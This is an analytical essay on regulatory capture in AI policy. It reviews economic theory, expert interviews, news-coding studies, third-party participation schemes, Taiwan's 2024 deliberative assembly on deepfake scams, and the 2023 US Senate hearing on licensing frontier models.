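# Regulatory capture in AI policymaking, and whether a wider range of voices can prevent it

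## What regulatory capture is and how to recognise it

Regulatory capture is a policy outcome against the public interest that results from the influence of the regulated industry. Economists and political scientists developed the idea by studying railways, airlines, trucking and banks, and it is now a common charge in debates over artificial intelligence (AI). Governments in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom are writing rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies can build into their products. A handful of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable of these models, hold most of the technical knowledge and much of the money. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Officials can hardly write workable rules without help from these developers. The fear is that the developers will use that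 role to turn the rules in their own favour. A common suggestion is that governments should also hear from the wider AI ecosystem, meaning everyone else with a stake in the rules: firms that build on the models, start-ups, researchers, civil society groups, workers, creators and users.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, define regulatory capture as policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. A bad law that no company asked for is therefore not capture, and neither is a good law that companies lobbied for or a lobbying campaign that failed. They consider some industry participation unavoidable and even desirable, because companies can show officials how the technology works. The harm need not lie in the text of a rule. A regulator can quietly exempt one company, a legislature can underfund an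 agency, and a weak federal law can override stronger state laws (preemption).

The first condition is hard to apply because people disagree about what AI regulation should achieve. Wei and colleagues put that question to experts in 17 interviews and collected 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. Two people can therefore agree on who lobbied whom and still disagree about whether the result was capture, because one cares more about innovation and the other about fairness.

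### Strict rules that keep rivals out

The modern theory begins with George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he attacked the belief that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. He wrote that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. The idea has been associated with him ever since, although he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

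Stigler's argument has a demand side and a supply side. On the demand side, an industry can ask the state for cash, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products, or help in fixing prices. A barrier to entry keeps the gain with existing firms, whereas a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. Stigler therefore expected every industry with enough political power to try to control entry. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American airline regulator, which had not let in a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

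On the supply side, Stigler had to explain why a democracy would grant such favours. By his figure, American quotas on imported oil cost consumers $5 billion or more a year. Spread over some 200 million people, that is about $25 each, less than it would cost anyone to study the quotas and organise against them. For the refiners, the same money justified a serious political effort. Voters choose representatives rarely, and on many issues at once. A representative who refuses ten large industries faces ten funded efforts to elect someone more compliant, and cannot keep the seat by relying on support from people who were each spared a few dollars. Parties need votes and resources, and Stigler conjectured that more concentrated industries can put more resources into political campaigning.

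Stigler's evidence was mixed. State weight limits on trucks in the early 1930s fitted the theory fairly well. They were looser where farmers owned many trucks, and tighter where railways ran the short hauls on which trucks competed with them. His study of occupational licensing was weaker, and more than half of its estimates were not statistically significant. Veterinarians were the only occupation in the sample with a well-defined set of customers, the livestock farmers, and they won licensing later in states with a lot of livestock. This suggests that organised opposition could at least delay an industry in getting the regulation it wanted. Fifty years later, an essay in ProMarket, an online publication of Stigler's university, listed overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses and gave its most famous line as the main example.

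Applied to AI, the theory predicts that frontier developers will favour obligations that they can afford and their challengers cannot. These challengers include start-ups and the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. But a rule can burden small firms more and still be worth having. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) describes how the economist Sam Peltzman makes this point with drug approval and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010. Both aimed at safety, and both imposed fixed costs that large firms carry more easily. Many smaller banks left the market after Dodd-Frank. A rule's tilt towards big companies is a reason to examine it more closely, but it isn't proof of capture.

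Developers are one of several organised interests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists groups whose business AI threatens, including the health care industry, lawyers, schools and universities, and media companies. They would also have reason to press a central AI regulator for protection, and Stigler's logic applies to them as well as to refiners.

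### Weak rules, or none

Stigler described firms that want regulation, but most complaints about capture in recent decades concern firms that want less of it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call this corrosive capture, in which organised firms make a rule or its enforcement weaker than the legislature intended or the public interest would recommend. Their examples come mostly from finance. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies declared that state mortgage laws did not bind the banks they supervised, and banks could also choose the legal form that gave them the most lenient supervisor. Firms should find it easier to campaign for weaker rules than for entry barriers, because lower costs benefit a whole industry, whereas an entry barrier divides it into winners and losers. Carpenter and Moss caution that deregulation is harder to call capture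 when voters have repeatedly backed it than when an agency has drifted away from its statute.

Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed also feared corrosive capture. They worried about exemptions for particular companies, duties shifted from model developers to the firms that deploy the models, and industry regulating itself. Only three raised the effect of rules on competition, and two of those doubted that it mattered much. One said that developers had yet to turn their products into successful businesses and so had no market position to defend, a claim that is already out of date. The other thought that the billion-dollar cost of training runs already kept rivals out, even without regulation.

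The two models call for opposite remedies. Repealing a strict rule that incumbents secured helps their competitors and customers, but repealing a useful rule that firms have weakened gives those firms more of what they wanted. Carpenter and Moss therefore ask how severe the capture is. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no rule or an entirely new one. Under weak capture, industry influence has reduced the rule's benefits, but the rule is still better than nothing. They expect weak capture to be fairly common. In the book's conclusion, they judge that the fully captured regulator of Stigler's theory is most likely rare, if it exists at all.

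People can allege regulatory capture whether a proposal is strict or weak. A company that dislikes a strict proposal can say it protects larger competitors, and a campaigner who dislikes a weak one can say it favours industry. Wei and colleagues question whether some of these accusations are sincere, particularly when the company making them stands to gain.

### What it takes to show capture

Stigler inferred a policy's purpose from its effects by looking at who gained from it. Carpenter and Moss think economists adopted this method far too readily. They quote the economist Roger Noll on the method's flaw, which is that every regulation moves income from some people to others, so a search for winners is bound to find some.

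Carpenter and Moss give the example of the federal standard for cotton dust in textile mills. Once the large mills had paid to comply, they stopped asking for changes. The economist Kip Viscusi presumed that the mills now valued the standard as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, the many obstacles to changing any American law, or broad public support could explain their silence just as well.

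A claim of regulatory capture needs three things. The first is an account of the public interest that is specific enough for others to dispute and perhaps refute. The second is evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. The third is evidence that the industry deliberately acted to bring about the shift and was effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. A motive or a good quotation is not enough. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because such a body would in time come round to the railroads' view. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as a sign that the railroads had captured the first national regulator, but it shows only that one lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected them to.

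*Detecting and Measuring Capture*, Carpenter's chapter in the book, lists other reasons why an agency's decisions might match an industry's wishes. Officials may be representing people they ought to represent, or the industry and the public may want the same thing on that point. *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, in The Regulatory Review, points out that lobbying can be observed but influence cannot. To find influence, an investigator has to estimate what the regulator would have done if nobody had lobbied.

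Carpenter and Moss accept that such a high standard will miss some real cases. It may miss many in AI, because most information about industry influence is not public, which is why Wei and colleagues used interviews. According to a second essay in ProMarket, the field also lacks agreed metrics and unbiased auditors to apply them. The best available evidence is often a dated sequence: a draft rule, a company's written request, the changed text, and the reason officials gave for the change. This does not prove capture, but it is much stronger evidence than the fact that a company liked the result.

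### The channels of influence

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts: one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, and ten people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them European. Nobody they approached worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible channels and asked which mattered most in AI policy at the time. The counts therefore record which channels a small, hand-picked group of outsiders thought important when prompted, and do not measure how much any channel has changed a rule.

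Most of the experts did not believe US policy on general-purpose AI reflected capture at that time, though many were uneasy about how much influence industry already had. There was not yet much to capture, because the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were not enforcing any regulation of general-purpose AI.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which draws on work by the philosopher Thomas Metcalf, names three features that make a sector prone to capture: rapid innovation, a gap in knowledge between industry and regulators, and concentrated resources. AI has all three, and they contribute to capture in different ways.

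Advocacy, meaning meetings, dinners, hearings and other ordinary lobbying, came up in 13 interviews. Concentrated money matters most here. According to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them. In Brussels, industry accounted for 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission took in 2023. Trade associations add to the effect, since large companies may have more say over an association's position than small members do. An official who believes she is hearing an industry's consensus may be hearing its biggest firms. Several companies that support regulation in public have also been much less supportive of it in private.

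The revolving door is the movement of people between jobs in government and jobs in industry. AI makes this easier because few people understand the technology and both sides want to hire them. One expert, who compared AI to the young nuclear energy industry of the 1950s, thought the revolving door especially likely because AI policy has few credible leaders who are independent of the industry and would not look for a job there after working in government. Another recalled that the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had become a policy executive at Microsoft, and that Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. This is evidence that Microsoft had access, but not that any rule changed as a result. Companies have also helped to pay for technical staff in Congress. According to a former staffer, their advice sometimes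 makes the most extreme forms of regulation less likely, which may reflect capture or just competent advice. Two of the experts did not consider the revolving door a major problem in AI yet.

Information capture is influence gained by controlling the amount, complexity or source of the information regulators rely on. One form, agenda-setting, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than anything else. Companies tell legislators that regulation would lose the United States a race with China, or that safety and innovation conflict. They publish voluntary commitments that become the starting point for law, though Wei and colleagues add that such commitments can do good. Companies also prefer to argue about engineering details, which puts legislators at a disadvantage and may leave civil society groups with nothing to say.

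In nine interviews, experts brought up information management, which means choosing what officials get to know. A developer learns what its model can do before anyone else, and can decide what to publish. The experts' examples included OpenAI, which disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and the general lack of disclosure about training data. The rapid pace of AI development makes this worse, since what a regulator has learned may describe last year's system. Information overload, the tactic of sending officials more material than they can assess, came up in only one interview.

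Cultural capture is harder to identify. Officials may favour people they identify with, know socially or admire for their status. Status came up in seven interviews. Some executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside critics as out of date and present "the builders" as the only people who understand AI, and some politicians like to be seen with a famous chief executive. The companies also benefit from employing so many of the people with AI expertise. However, none of the experts thought that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry in the way some scholars describe in finance. Carpenter and Moss require the same evidence for cultural capture as for every other kind. A change in the intellectual climate counts only if companies deliberately worked for it and it harmed the public.

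Companies can also influence policymakers through third parties, and participants in ten interviews named academia as one of these. Research on large models needs computing power that universities mostly lack, so researchers depend on collaboration with companies and may favour questions that are useful to those companies. Companies also don't need to pay scholars to change their views, because they can find scholars who already agree with them and give them a chair, a grant or a seat on an advisory board.

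In seven interviews, experts named the media, giving sponsored articles and jointly hosted events as examples. Two experts remarked, however, that some outlets are strongly hostile to technology companies. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of AI coverage in *The New York Times* in which 67% of quotations came from representatives of technology companies and 6% from civil society. Reporters covering a fast-moving technical subject go to the people who know what is coming next, and those people work for the developers.

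Private standards bodies and auditors do part of a regulator's work. Standards matter especially in AI because few tests of a model's safety are settled, and whoever writes the test largely decides what compliance means. Helping to write standards takes years of staff time, which large companies can spare. One expert suspected that some companies were deliberately slowing the work down. Independent evaluators are outside organisations that test a developer's models or audit its safety practices. They may lack independence from the companies they assess, and they belong to the same social and professional circles.

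### A count of news articles

The study by Birhane and colleagues is the largest attempt so far to catalogue these tactics in AI. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss press reports. They also read the literature on capture in tobacco, oil and pharmaceuticals, and drew up a list of 27 mechanisms in five categories. Two members of the team then read each of 100 news articles and marked the mechanisms they found. Twenty-five articles were a random sample from a collection that researchers had built in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from the months around four events: the AI summits in the United Kingdom, South Korea and France, and the closing negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

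They found 249 instances, 79 in the 25 collected articles and 170 in the 75 from Reuters. All but 11 of the articles contained at least one. The most common categories were attempts to shape public debate and what they call "elusion of law", which covers breaches and contentious interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. Nearly half of the articles also included an argument that served to justify such conduct, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

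A count like this can show which tactics reporters have described, how varied they are, and which arguments appear alongside them. It also gives other researchers a list to test. It cannot show how often capture happens, because the articles are not a sample of policy decisions. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the collected articles and in 3% of those from Reuters. We can learn a lot from that gap about how people choose and write news stories, but almost nothing about how much lobbying took place. Articles averaged about three tactics around the French summit of 2025 and about two around the earlier events, but a change in what Reuters chose to cover could produce the same rise.

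The coding is also open to doubt. Before conferring, the two readers marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 of the 100 articles and had no mechanisms in common in 35. They settled their differences by discussion and dropped any labels they could not agree on. This is normal for such material, but the low initial agreement suggests that these mechanisms are hard to recognise in an article.

More important, most of the 27 mechanisms are things companies do, while the two-part test also requires a result. The list includes exaggerating what a product can do and complaining in public about unfair rules, but a company can do both and still not get the policy it wants. Breaking copyright law may be serious wrongdoing even if no official has bent a rule. The authors state that they did not set out to measure the extent of capture and that their results do not show cause and effect, and one of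 them repeated the point about causation in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. Yet they write of the "extent and breadth" of capture and urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency. They may be right about the danger, but to establish it someone would have to follow particular rules from draft to final text.

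## Why outside voices might prevent capture, and when they would not

A company is less likely to bend a rule in its favor if someone with the opposite interest is pushing back. Most proposals to widen participation in AI policy rest on this idea. Economists and legal scholars developed it long before anyone applied it to AI, and their work also shows where it fails.

### Competition among pressure groups

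Stigler described an industry that lobbies while the people who pay for its favours stay quiet. Becker's *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983) models both sides as lobbying, one for a subsidy and the other to avoid paying for it. The outcome depends on how good each group is at producing political pressure, how much extra pressure adds to its influence, how many members it has, and the deadweight cost, which is the value that a policy destroys instead of transferring. If a subsidy gives one group $50 and costs everyone else $60, the deadweight cost is $10.

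As a policy's deadweight cost rises, the winners get less for every dollar the losers give up, so the winners have less reason to push for it and the losers have more reason to resist. Wasteful favours should therefore meet more opposition than less wasteful ones, and a policy that corrects a real market failure should pass most easily. Becker concluded that the same contest can produce both useful regulation and favours for the powerful.

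The economist Arye Hillman objects that Becker counted the waste a policy causes but left out the waste from lobbying. Lobbyists on both sides draw salaries, so a new lobby costs money even when it stops a bad rule. A bigger problem is that Becker's argument requires the losers to be able to form a lobby, which some invented figures can illustrate.

Suppose a legislature is choosing between a strong safety rule and a weak one. The weak rule saves five frontier developers $10 million each, but it costs everyone else $200 million in damage because models fail more often. The 1,000 downstream firms that build on the models or use them together bear $40 million of this, and 100 million members of the public bear the other $160 million. A serious lobbying campaign costs $2 million.

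| Group | Members | Effect of the weak rule on each | Total effect | Members whose whole stake would cover one campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 5 | +$10 million | +$50 million | 1 |
| Downstream firms | 1,000 | −$40,000 | −$40 million | 50 |
| The public | 100 million | −$1.60 | −$160 million | 1.25 million |

A single developer could pay for the campaign alone and come out $8 million ahead if it won. The money would be well spent even if it raised the chance of winning by only 25 percentage points. The 1,000 downstream firms could organise too, since splitting the cost equally would mean each paid $2,000 to avoid a $40,000 loss. But each firm would do better still if the other 999 paid, so whether they organise depends largely on whether they already have a trade association. The public has by far the most to lose in total but will almost certainly do nothing, because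 each person would save only $1.60, which is too little to justify an evening reading the bill. Each person's equal share of the campaign's cost would be two cents, which is less than it would cost to collect.

Any organised resistance will therefore come from the downstream firms, which bear a fifth of the losses. If they win, the public keeps its $160 million without having done anything. This is a good argument for hearing from the wider AI ecosystem, because a group that objects out of self-interest can also protect people who will never take part.

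Now suppose that an amendment relieves the downstream firms of some duties as well, so that each of them gains $10,000 from the weak rule. The rule is still a bad one, because companies gain $60 million in total while the public loses $160 million. But an official who asks for views will now hear from 1,005 companies in favour, nearly all of them small, and from hardly anyone against. The downstream firms' support strengthens the developers' case, which no longer looks like special pleading by five rich companies.

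The same firms will oppose developers on clauses that shift duties on to them and side with developers on clauses that reduce duties for everybody.

### Giving a third party real powers

In the amended example nobody speaks for the public, so somebody would have to create a body that does. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) proposes a way to do this called tripartism, in which a public interest group joins the regulator and the firm as a full third party. The group sees all the information the regulator sees, takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and has the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the statute. The book's simplest example is workplace safety, where most Australian states had recently moved in this direction. An elected union representative accompanies the inspector, asks questions at the closing meeting, receives the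 report, and can take enforcement action if the inspector will not.

Regulators and firms often get better results by cooperating than by fighting over the letter of the law, but the conditions that help them cooperate, such as wide discretion and long acquaintance, also help firms capture or corrupt the regulator. To solve this dilemma, Ayres and Braithwaite start from a game that the political scientist John Scholz devised, in which an agency polices a factory's sulphur emissions. A flexible agency overlooks technical violations if the firm makes real reductions, and a strict one insists on every detail.

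| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm cooperates | 100 tons removed; firm pays $2 million | 125 tons removed; firm pays $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons removed; firm pays $1 million | 75 tons removed; firm pays $3 million |

If the firm and the agency play only once, the firm saves $1 million by evading, whatever the agency does, and the agency removes 25 more tons by being strict, whatever the firm does. The result is 75 tons removed for $3 million, although both would prefer 100 tons for $2 million. They can reach that better outcome if they play repeatedly. Suppose the agency plays tit for tat, starting out flexible and then copying the firm's last move. A firm that evades once saves $1 million in that round. When it cooperates again in the next round, the agency is still strict, so the firm pays $4 million instead of $2 million. Evading is then worthwhile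 only for a firm that values next round's money at less than half of this round's.

Ayres and Braithwaite add lobbying to this game. They suppose that lobbying can make the agency give weight to the firm's costs, up to the point where it wants exactly what the firm wants. If the two sides had been cooperating, the agency may stay flexible while the firm starts to cheat, which they call inefficient capture. If the two had been fighting, the agency may stop punishing a firm that keeps cheating. They call this zero-sum capture, though they expect the public often to lose more than the firm gains. But lobbying can also end a fight by persuading the agency to stop punishing firms that are willing to cooperate. They call this efficient capture and welcome it because both sides gain. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, it would be influence, not capture.

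The good effect is hard to get without the bad ones. In Scholz's figures, strictness removes 25 more tons and costs the firm $2 million more whether the firm is honest or cheating. An agency that only cares more about the firm's costs will therefore be lenient with both kinds of firm or with neither. Ayres and Braithwaite want regulators to learn a professional ethic that treats punishing a cooperating firm and excusing a cheating one as equally wrong. They also want someone else to be able to punish the cheating firm.

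Third parties can deter capture by making it more expensive. If several groups can each take enforcement action, a firm that wants to cheat has to win over the agency and every group, because any of them can go to court. With *N* groups, and the same lobbying cost *L* for each body, the total cost rises from *L* to (*N* + 1)*L*, while the gain from cheating stays the same. Suppose it costs $300,000 to win over each body (another invented figure), and a cooperating firm would gain $1 million by evading. Capturing the agency alone would be profitable, but winning over three groups as well would bring the cost to $1.2 million, so the firm would do better to comply. Some campaigners also can't be bought. Ayres and Braithwaite doubt that any company would be foolish enough to offer a bribe to Ralph Nader, the American consumer advocate.

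Firms can also capture public interest groups, and any body set up to oversee those groups could be captured too. Ayres and Braithwaite borrow a solution from the economics of contestable markets, where a firm with few competitors keeps its prices down because it fears that high prices would attract a new one. They propose that groups compete for the seat in regulatory negotiations and that group leaders face rivals for their own posts. Every member of every group should have access to information about regulatory deals, so that rivals can spot a sell-out. A firm that bought off all the existing groups would then give other people a reason to found a new one.

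They concede that this is hard to arrange. It may be especially hard in AI, because a new group would need people who can judge a developer's test results, and developers pay such people very well.

The opposite worry is that a third party will be too zealous and attack firms that are doing their best. Scholz himself found some support for this in 34 American states, where workplace safety enforcement was less effective when labour was more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that he measured involvement by the number of complaints workers filed, and that workers may complain more because enforcement is poor. A right to complain is also very different from a seat in the negotiations. They argue that exclusion makes groups more zealous, because a group with no say over results can offer its members only symbolic victories. Their examples of powerful groups that chose to cooperate are the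 Australian and Swedish trade union confederations, but these are very large, and a small campaign group might behave differently with the same powers.

Ayres and Braithwaite meant tripartism for enforcing rules that a legislature has already settled. They thought a single group would be too narrow a basis for writing the rules. Most disputes over AI so far have been about what the rules should be, so the scheme only partly applies. Ayres and Braithwaite also warned that it will not work where the weaker party lacks a power base and an information base, and that legal rights alone supply neither. The state may have to pay for that party's technical consultants.

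The third party doesn't need to be selfless. They suggest that flour millers may be the best group to challenge a cosy arrangement that keeps wheat prices high, and that car rental firms could police the quality of cars. Downstream firms could do the same for AI models, as long as their interests really conflict with the developers'.

### The conditions for a useful outside voice

The example and the game suggest four conditions for outside voices to prevent capture. The first is that an outside group must want something different from the regulated firms on the particular point at issue. The type of group doesn't reliably show this, since the downstream firms changed sides when a single clause changed. A list of the start-ups, academics and charities that officials consulted is therefore of little use until someone compares what each of them wanted with what the developers wanted, clause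 by clause.

An outside group also needs its own information. *Law Proofing the Future* describes how officials already rely on dominant companies for expertise. A group that depends on the same companies for facts can only repeat or distrust what they say. In Ayres and Braithwaite's game, a group that cannot tell whether a firm is cooperating does best to attack it regardless, which gives the firm less reason to cooperate. Downstream firms have information that developers may lack, because they see how a model fails in their own products.

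The group needs funding that the regulated firms do not control. A funder can influence it without demanding anything. A think tank that would lose half its budget by objecting to a clause will be slow to object, and if it stays silent, outsiders will not know why.

Officials must also be required to give the group a reasoned reply. Under tripartism, the group has leverage because it can go to court, and Ayres and Braithwaite think nobody would take it seriously in negotiations without that right. There is nothing to prosecute while a rule is still in draft, so the nearest equivalent is a duty on officials, preferably enforceable in court, to explain which objections they rejected and why. This would also leave a record of the objection, the answer and the final text, which is the kind of evidence needed to support any later claim of capture.

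A group can meet all four conditions and still want something that is bad for the public. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades, but the professions that AI threatens have reason to. A lawyers' association, for instance, has its own money, knows its field and has a clear conflict with developers. It might use its right to a reply to keep cheap legal advice off the market, which would check the developers' influence but leave the public worse off.

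### Four ways to choose who speaks

The usual method is an open call, such as a public consultation, to which anyone may send written views. Experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed supported such procedures because individuals and civil society groups can use them. But a good reply takes staff time, so an open call favours those with the most at stake. In the invented example, it would draw all five developers, possibly the downstream firms, and almost none of the people who stand to lose $1.60. Large numbers of replies can also overwhelm officials. One expert raised this possibility about the many industry comments on the AI Risk Management Framework, a guidance document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

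Officials can invite people quickly and have a real exchange with them, but their choices can worsen the imbalance as easily as correct it. In Ayres and Braithwaite's simplest scheme, the state or a council of groups also chooses who takes part, but rival groups compete for a single seat. Without that competition, officials tend to invite people they have already heard of.

Appointing experts helps most when capture stems from a lack of knowledge and least when it stems from money, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for or with the developers. Wei and colleagues note that an advisory council with too many industry members can become a route to capture.

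In random selection, organisers invite members of the public by lottery, give them information and time to talk, and record what they conclude. Nobody gets in by having a large stake or a budget, and the organisers cover most of the cost of taking part, so this is the one method likely to reach the people with $1.60 to lose. But those people begin with little knowledge and depend on whoever writes the briefing. They also disband afterwards, leaving no organisation to check whether officials ignored them.

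### Taiwan's assembly of 2024

Taiwan used random selection when fraudsters were advertising fake investments online with deepfakes, realistic AI-made images of real people. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' report on its *Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*, the ministry texted 200,000 randomly generated phone numbers and received 1,760 valid replies, a response rate of under 1%. The organisers, from a Taiwanese university and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, selected participants to match the population by sex, age and region. On 23 March 2024, 447 people met online for an afternoon in 44 small groups, 12 of which consisted of people who worked in digital jobs. Seven experts had advised on the briefing material, and eight answered the groups' questions.

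*Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024) reports on 436 participants who completed a questionnaire before and after a discussion. Afterward, 85.5% supported substantial fines for platforms that misuse AI, and 88.4% wanted platforms to detect and label AI-generated posts. But discussion lowered support for most proposals. The share who wanted platforms to disclose their algorithms fell from about 83% to 55.6%, which suggests that people listened to the objections. The questionnaire did not require participants to make hard choices. For example, 85.3% agreed that platforms should bear the main responsibility, and 86.2% agreed that the government should.

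Audrey Tang, who was Taiwan's digital minister at the time, has since given a more dramatic account. Tang says the participants were statistically the same as the wider population, and that more than 85% of them were happy with the resulting package and the rest could live with it. Tang also says that the advertisements came under legal regulation only two months later, and that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94% in 2025, leaving the problem "all but solved".

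The participants did not closely match the population. About 88% had a college degree or more, and 93% used a computer or the internet at work, although the organisers had aimed for 54%. The assembly's link to the law is also uncertain. Its topic was information integrity on large platforms, which is much wider than fraudulent advertising, and the ministry's report claims only that the results were in line with the government's draft anti-fraud act. The government was already working on fraud before the assembly met. Taiwan's Ministry of Justice dates the government's strategy to July 2022, its revision to May 2023, and Cabinet approval of the bill to 9 May 2024, 47 days after the assembly. The act came into force on 31 July, according to *Taiwan*, a briefing by the law firm Baker McKenzie.

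The law is strict. Under the ministry's enforcement rules, large platforms that leave a fraudulent advertisement up for more than 24 hours after an official notice face fines of up to NT$25 million (about US$780,000), the Taipei Times (2024) reported. The assembly may have added a clause to the law or eased its passage. Showing that would require comparing the bill with a draft from before 23 March, which the ministry's report does not do.

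The fall in scams has other possible causes. DKI APCSS's *Competing in the Cognitive Domain*, from a US defence institute in Hawaii, attributes a 50% fall in losses from online scams to a multi-agency programme that included tools to detect suspicious bank accounts and a website where the public could report scam advertisements. Investment fraud also persists. The Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Taiwan's 2025 misinformation survey* describes a survey in which 75% of respondents had received suspicious messages about investments. This does not contradict Tang's figure, which covers advertisements rather than messages, but it is evidence against the wider problem being solved.

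The assembly's participants had no power to make anyone answer them, but they gave officials evidence, which the platforms could not easily dismiss, that ordinary people who had heard the arguments still wanted firm rules. On 17 April the ministry discussed the results with large international technology companies, which presented their tools for detecting and labelling AI content and responded positively to the idea of submitting models to a government evaluation centre.

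### Remedies for AI policy

Wei and colleagues make recommendations, which they call preliminary, for each of the ways companies gain influence. The most urgent is to build expertise in government and civil society so that officials rely less on the industry's. This includes fully funding NIST and investing public money in computing infrastructure. Universities, think tanks and auditors would need independent funding, and academic researchers would need access to computing power and data without depending on a company's goodwill.

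Wei and colleagues recommend countering information capture by involving people from outside the industry earlier in policymaking. One expert told them that the stage before a proposal is drafted may matter most, because it determines what the draft looks like. Programmes that help consumers take part could make this earlier involvement possible, and reporting requirements would let regulators check what companies tell them. Wei and colleagues also cite research in favour of watchdogs, independent reviews of new rules, and public advocates who argue the public's side inside an agency.

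They suggest addressing the revolving door with stricter limits on the jobs officials may take after leaving government, and with ethics offices that know the AI industry well enough to spot a conflict of interest. Stricter job limits can make it harder for governments to hire people who understand the technology. Birhane and colleagues draw on campaigns against tobacco and oil companies and would go further, pointing to binding rules for all dealings between government and industry.

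The experts had less faith in disclosure. One thought that publishing lobbyists' meetings with officials would help only slightly, and most doubted that transparency would be enough. Many thought targeted measures could do little about cultural capture, though one thought it would help to make policymakers more aware of it. Wei and colleagues also repeat a suggestion from earlier research to recruit policymakers from more varied backgrounds. Wider participation takes time, so they call for research into methods that would not slow AI policy too much.

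## The 2023 proposal to license advanced models, and the reply from open-weight developers

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a US Senate subcommittee to regulate his own industry. Senator Richard Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming to Congress to plead for regulation. Altman's request is consistent with Stigler's expectation that established firms will seek control over entry to their industry. Within months, investors, academics and the makers of open-weight models were accusing the leading developers of attempting regulatory capture.

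### What Altman asked for

According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI development above a certain capability level and could take the licence away. A model would have to pass specific safety tests before its developer could release it. One test might check whether the model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. Independent experts would then audit whether the model met the standards.

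Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman where the threshold for licensing should fall. Altman thought the easiest approach would be to base it on the amount of computing power used in training, and to adjust the figure as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. Start-ups, independent researchers and open-source projects below the threshold would face lighter rules. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for much more powerful future systems, not for the models of 2023.

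The other two witnesses disagreed with each other. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wanted a safety review like the one American regulators apply to new drugs. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and wanted existing regulators to control risky uses of AI. Her plan would have shifted some of the burden from companies that train models to those that deploy them. Several senators sided with Altman. The law firm Pillsbury lists the Democrats Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and the Republican Lindsey Graham among those who supported an agency.

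Both witnesses and senators raised the risk of capture at the hearing. Marcus warned that a licensing scheme might do nothing but keep out small companies. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and suggested letting injured people sue the developers instead. Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, thought the companies would outmaneuver any agency that lacked money and scientists. Altman himself raised the danger of a regulatory burden that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not.

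### Who was in the room

The White House started with the largest developers in May 2023, when President Joe Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 21 July those four companies, together with Amazon, Meta and Inflection, announced voluntary commitments. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Biden had also met researchers in June, Harris had met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders in July, and officials had consulted 20 foreign governments. The document does not record what any of these groups asked for, so it cannot show whether the groups changed the commitments.

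The seven companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do. They also agreed to release model weights only when they intended to and after considering the security risks. This wording allowed open release, which mattered to Meta, the best known of the seven for publishing its weights. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2023) pointed out that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Eight more companies signed in September, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir.

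Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues hosted nine closed meetings, called AI Insight Forums, between 13 September and 6 December 2023. Miller's *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (2023) counts 22 guests at the first, about 60% of them prominent figures from technology companies, including Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. More than 65 senators attended but were not allowed to ask questions. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event* quotes Elizabeth Warren's objection that companies could lobby there "without anybody to push back against them".

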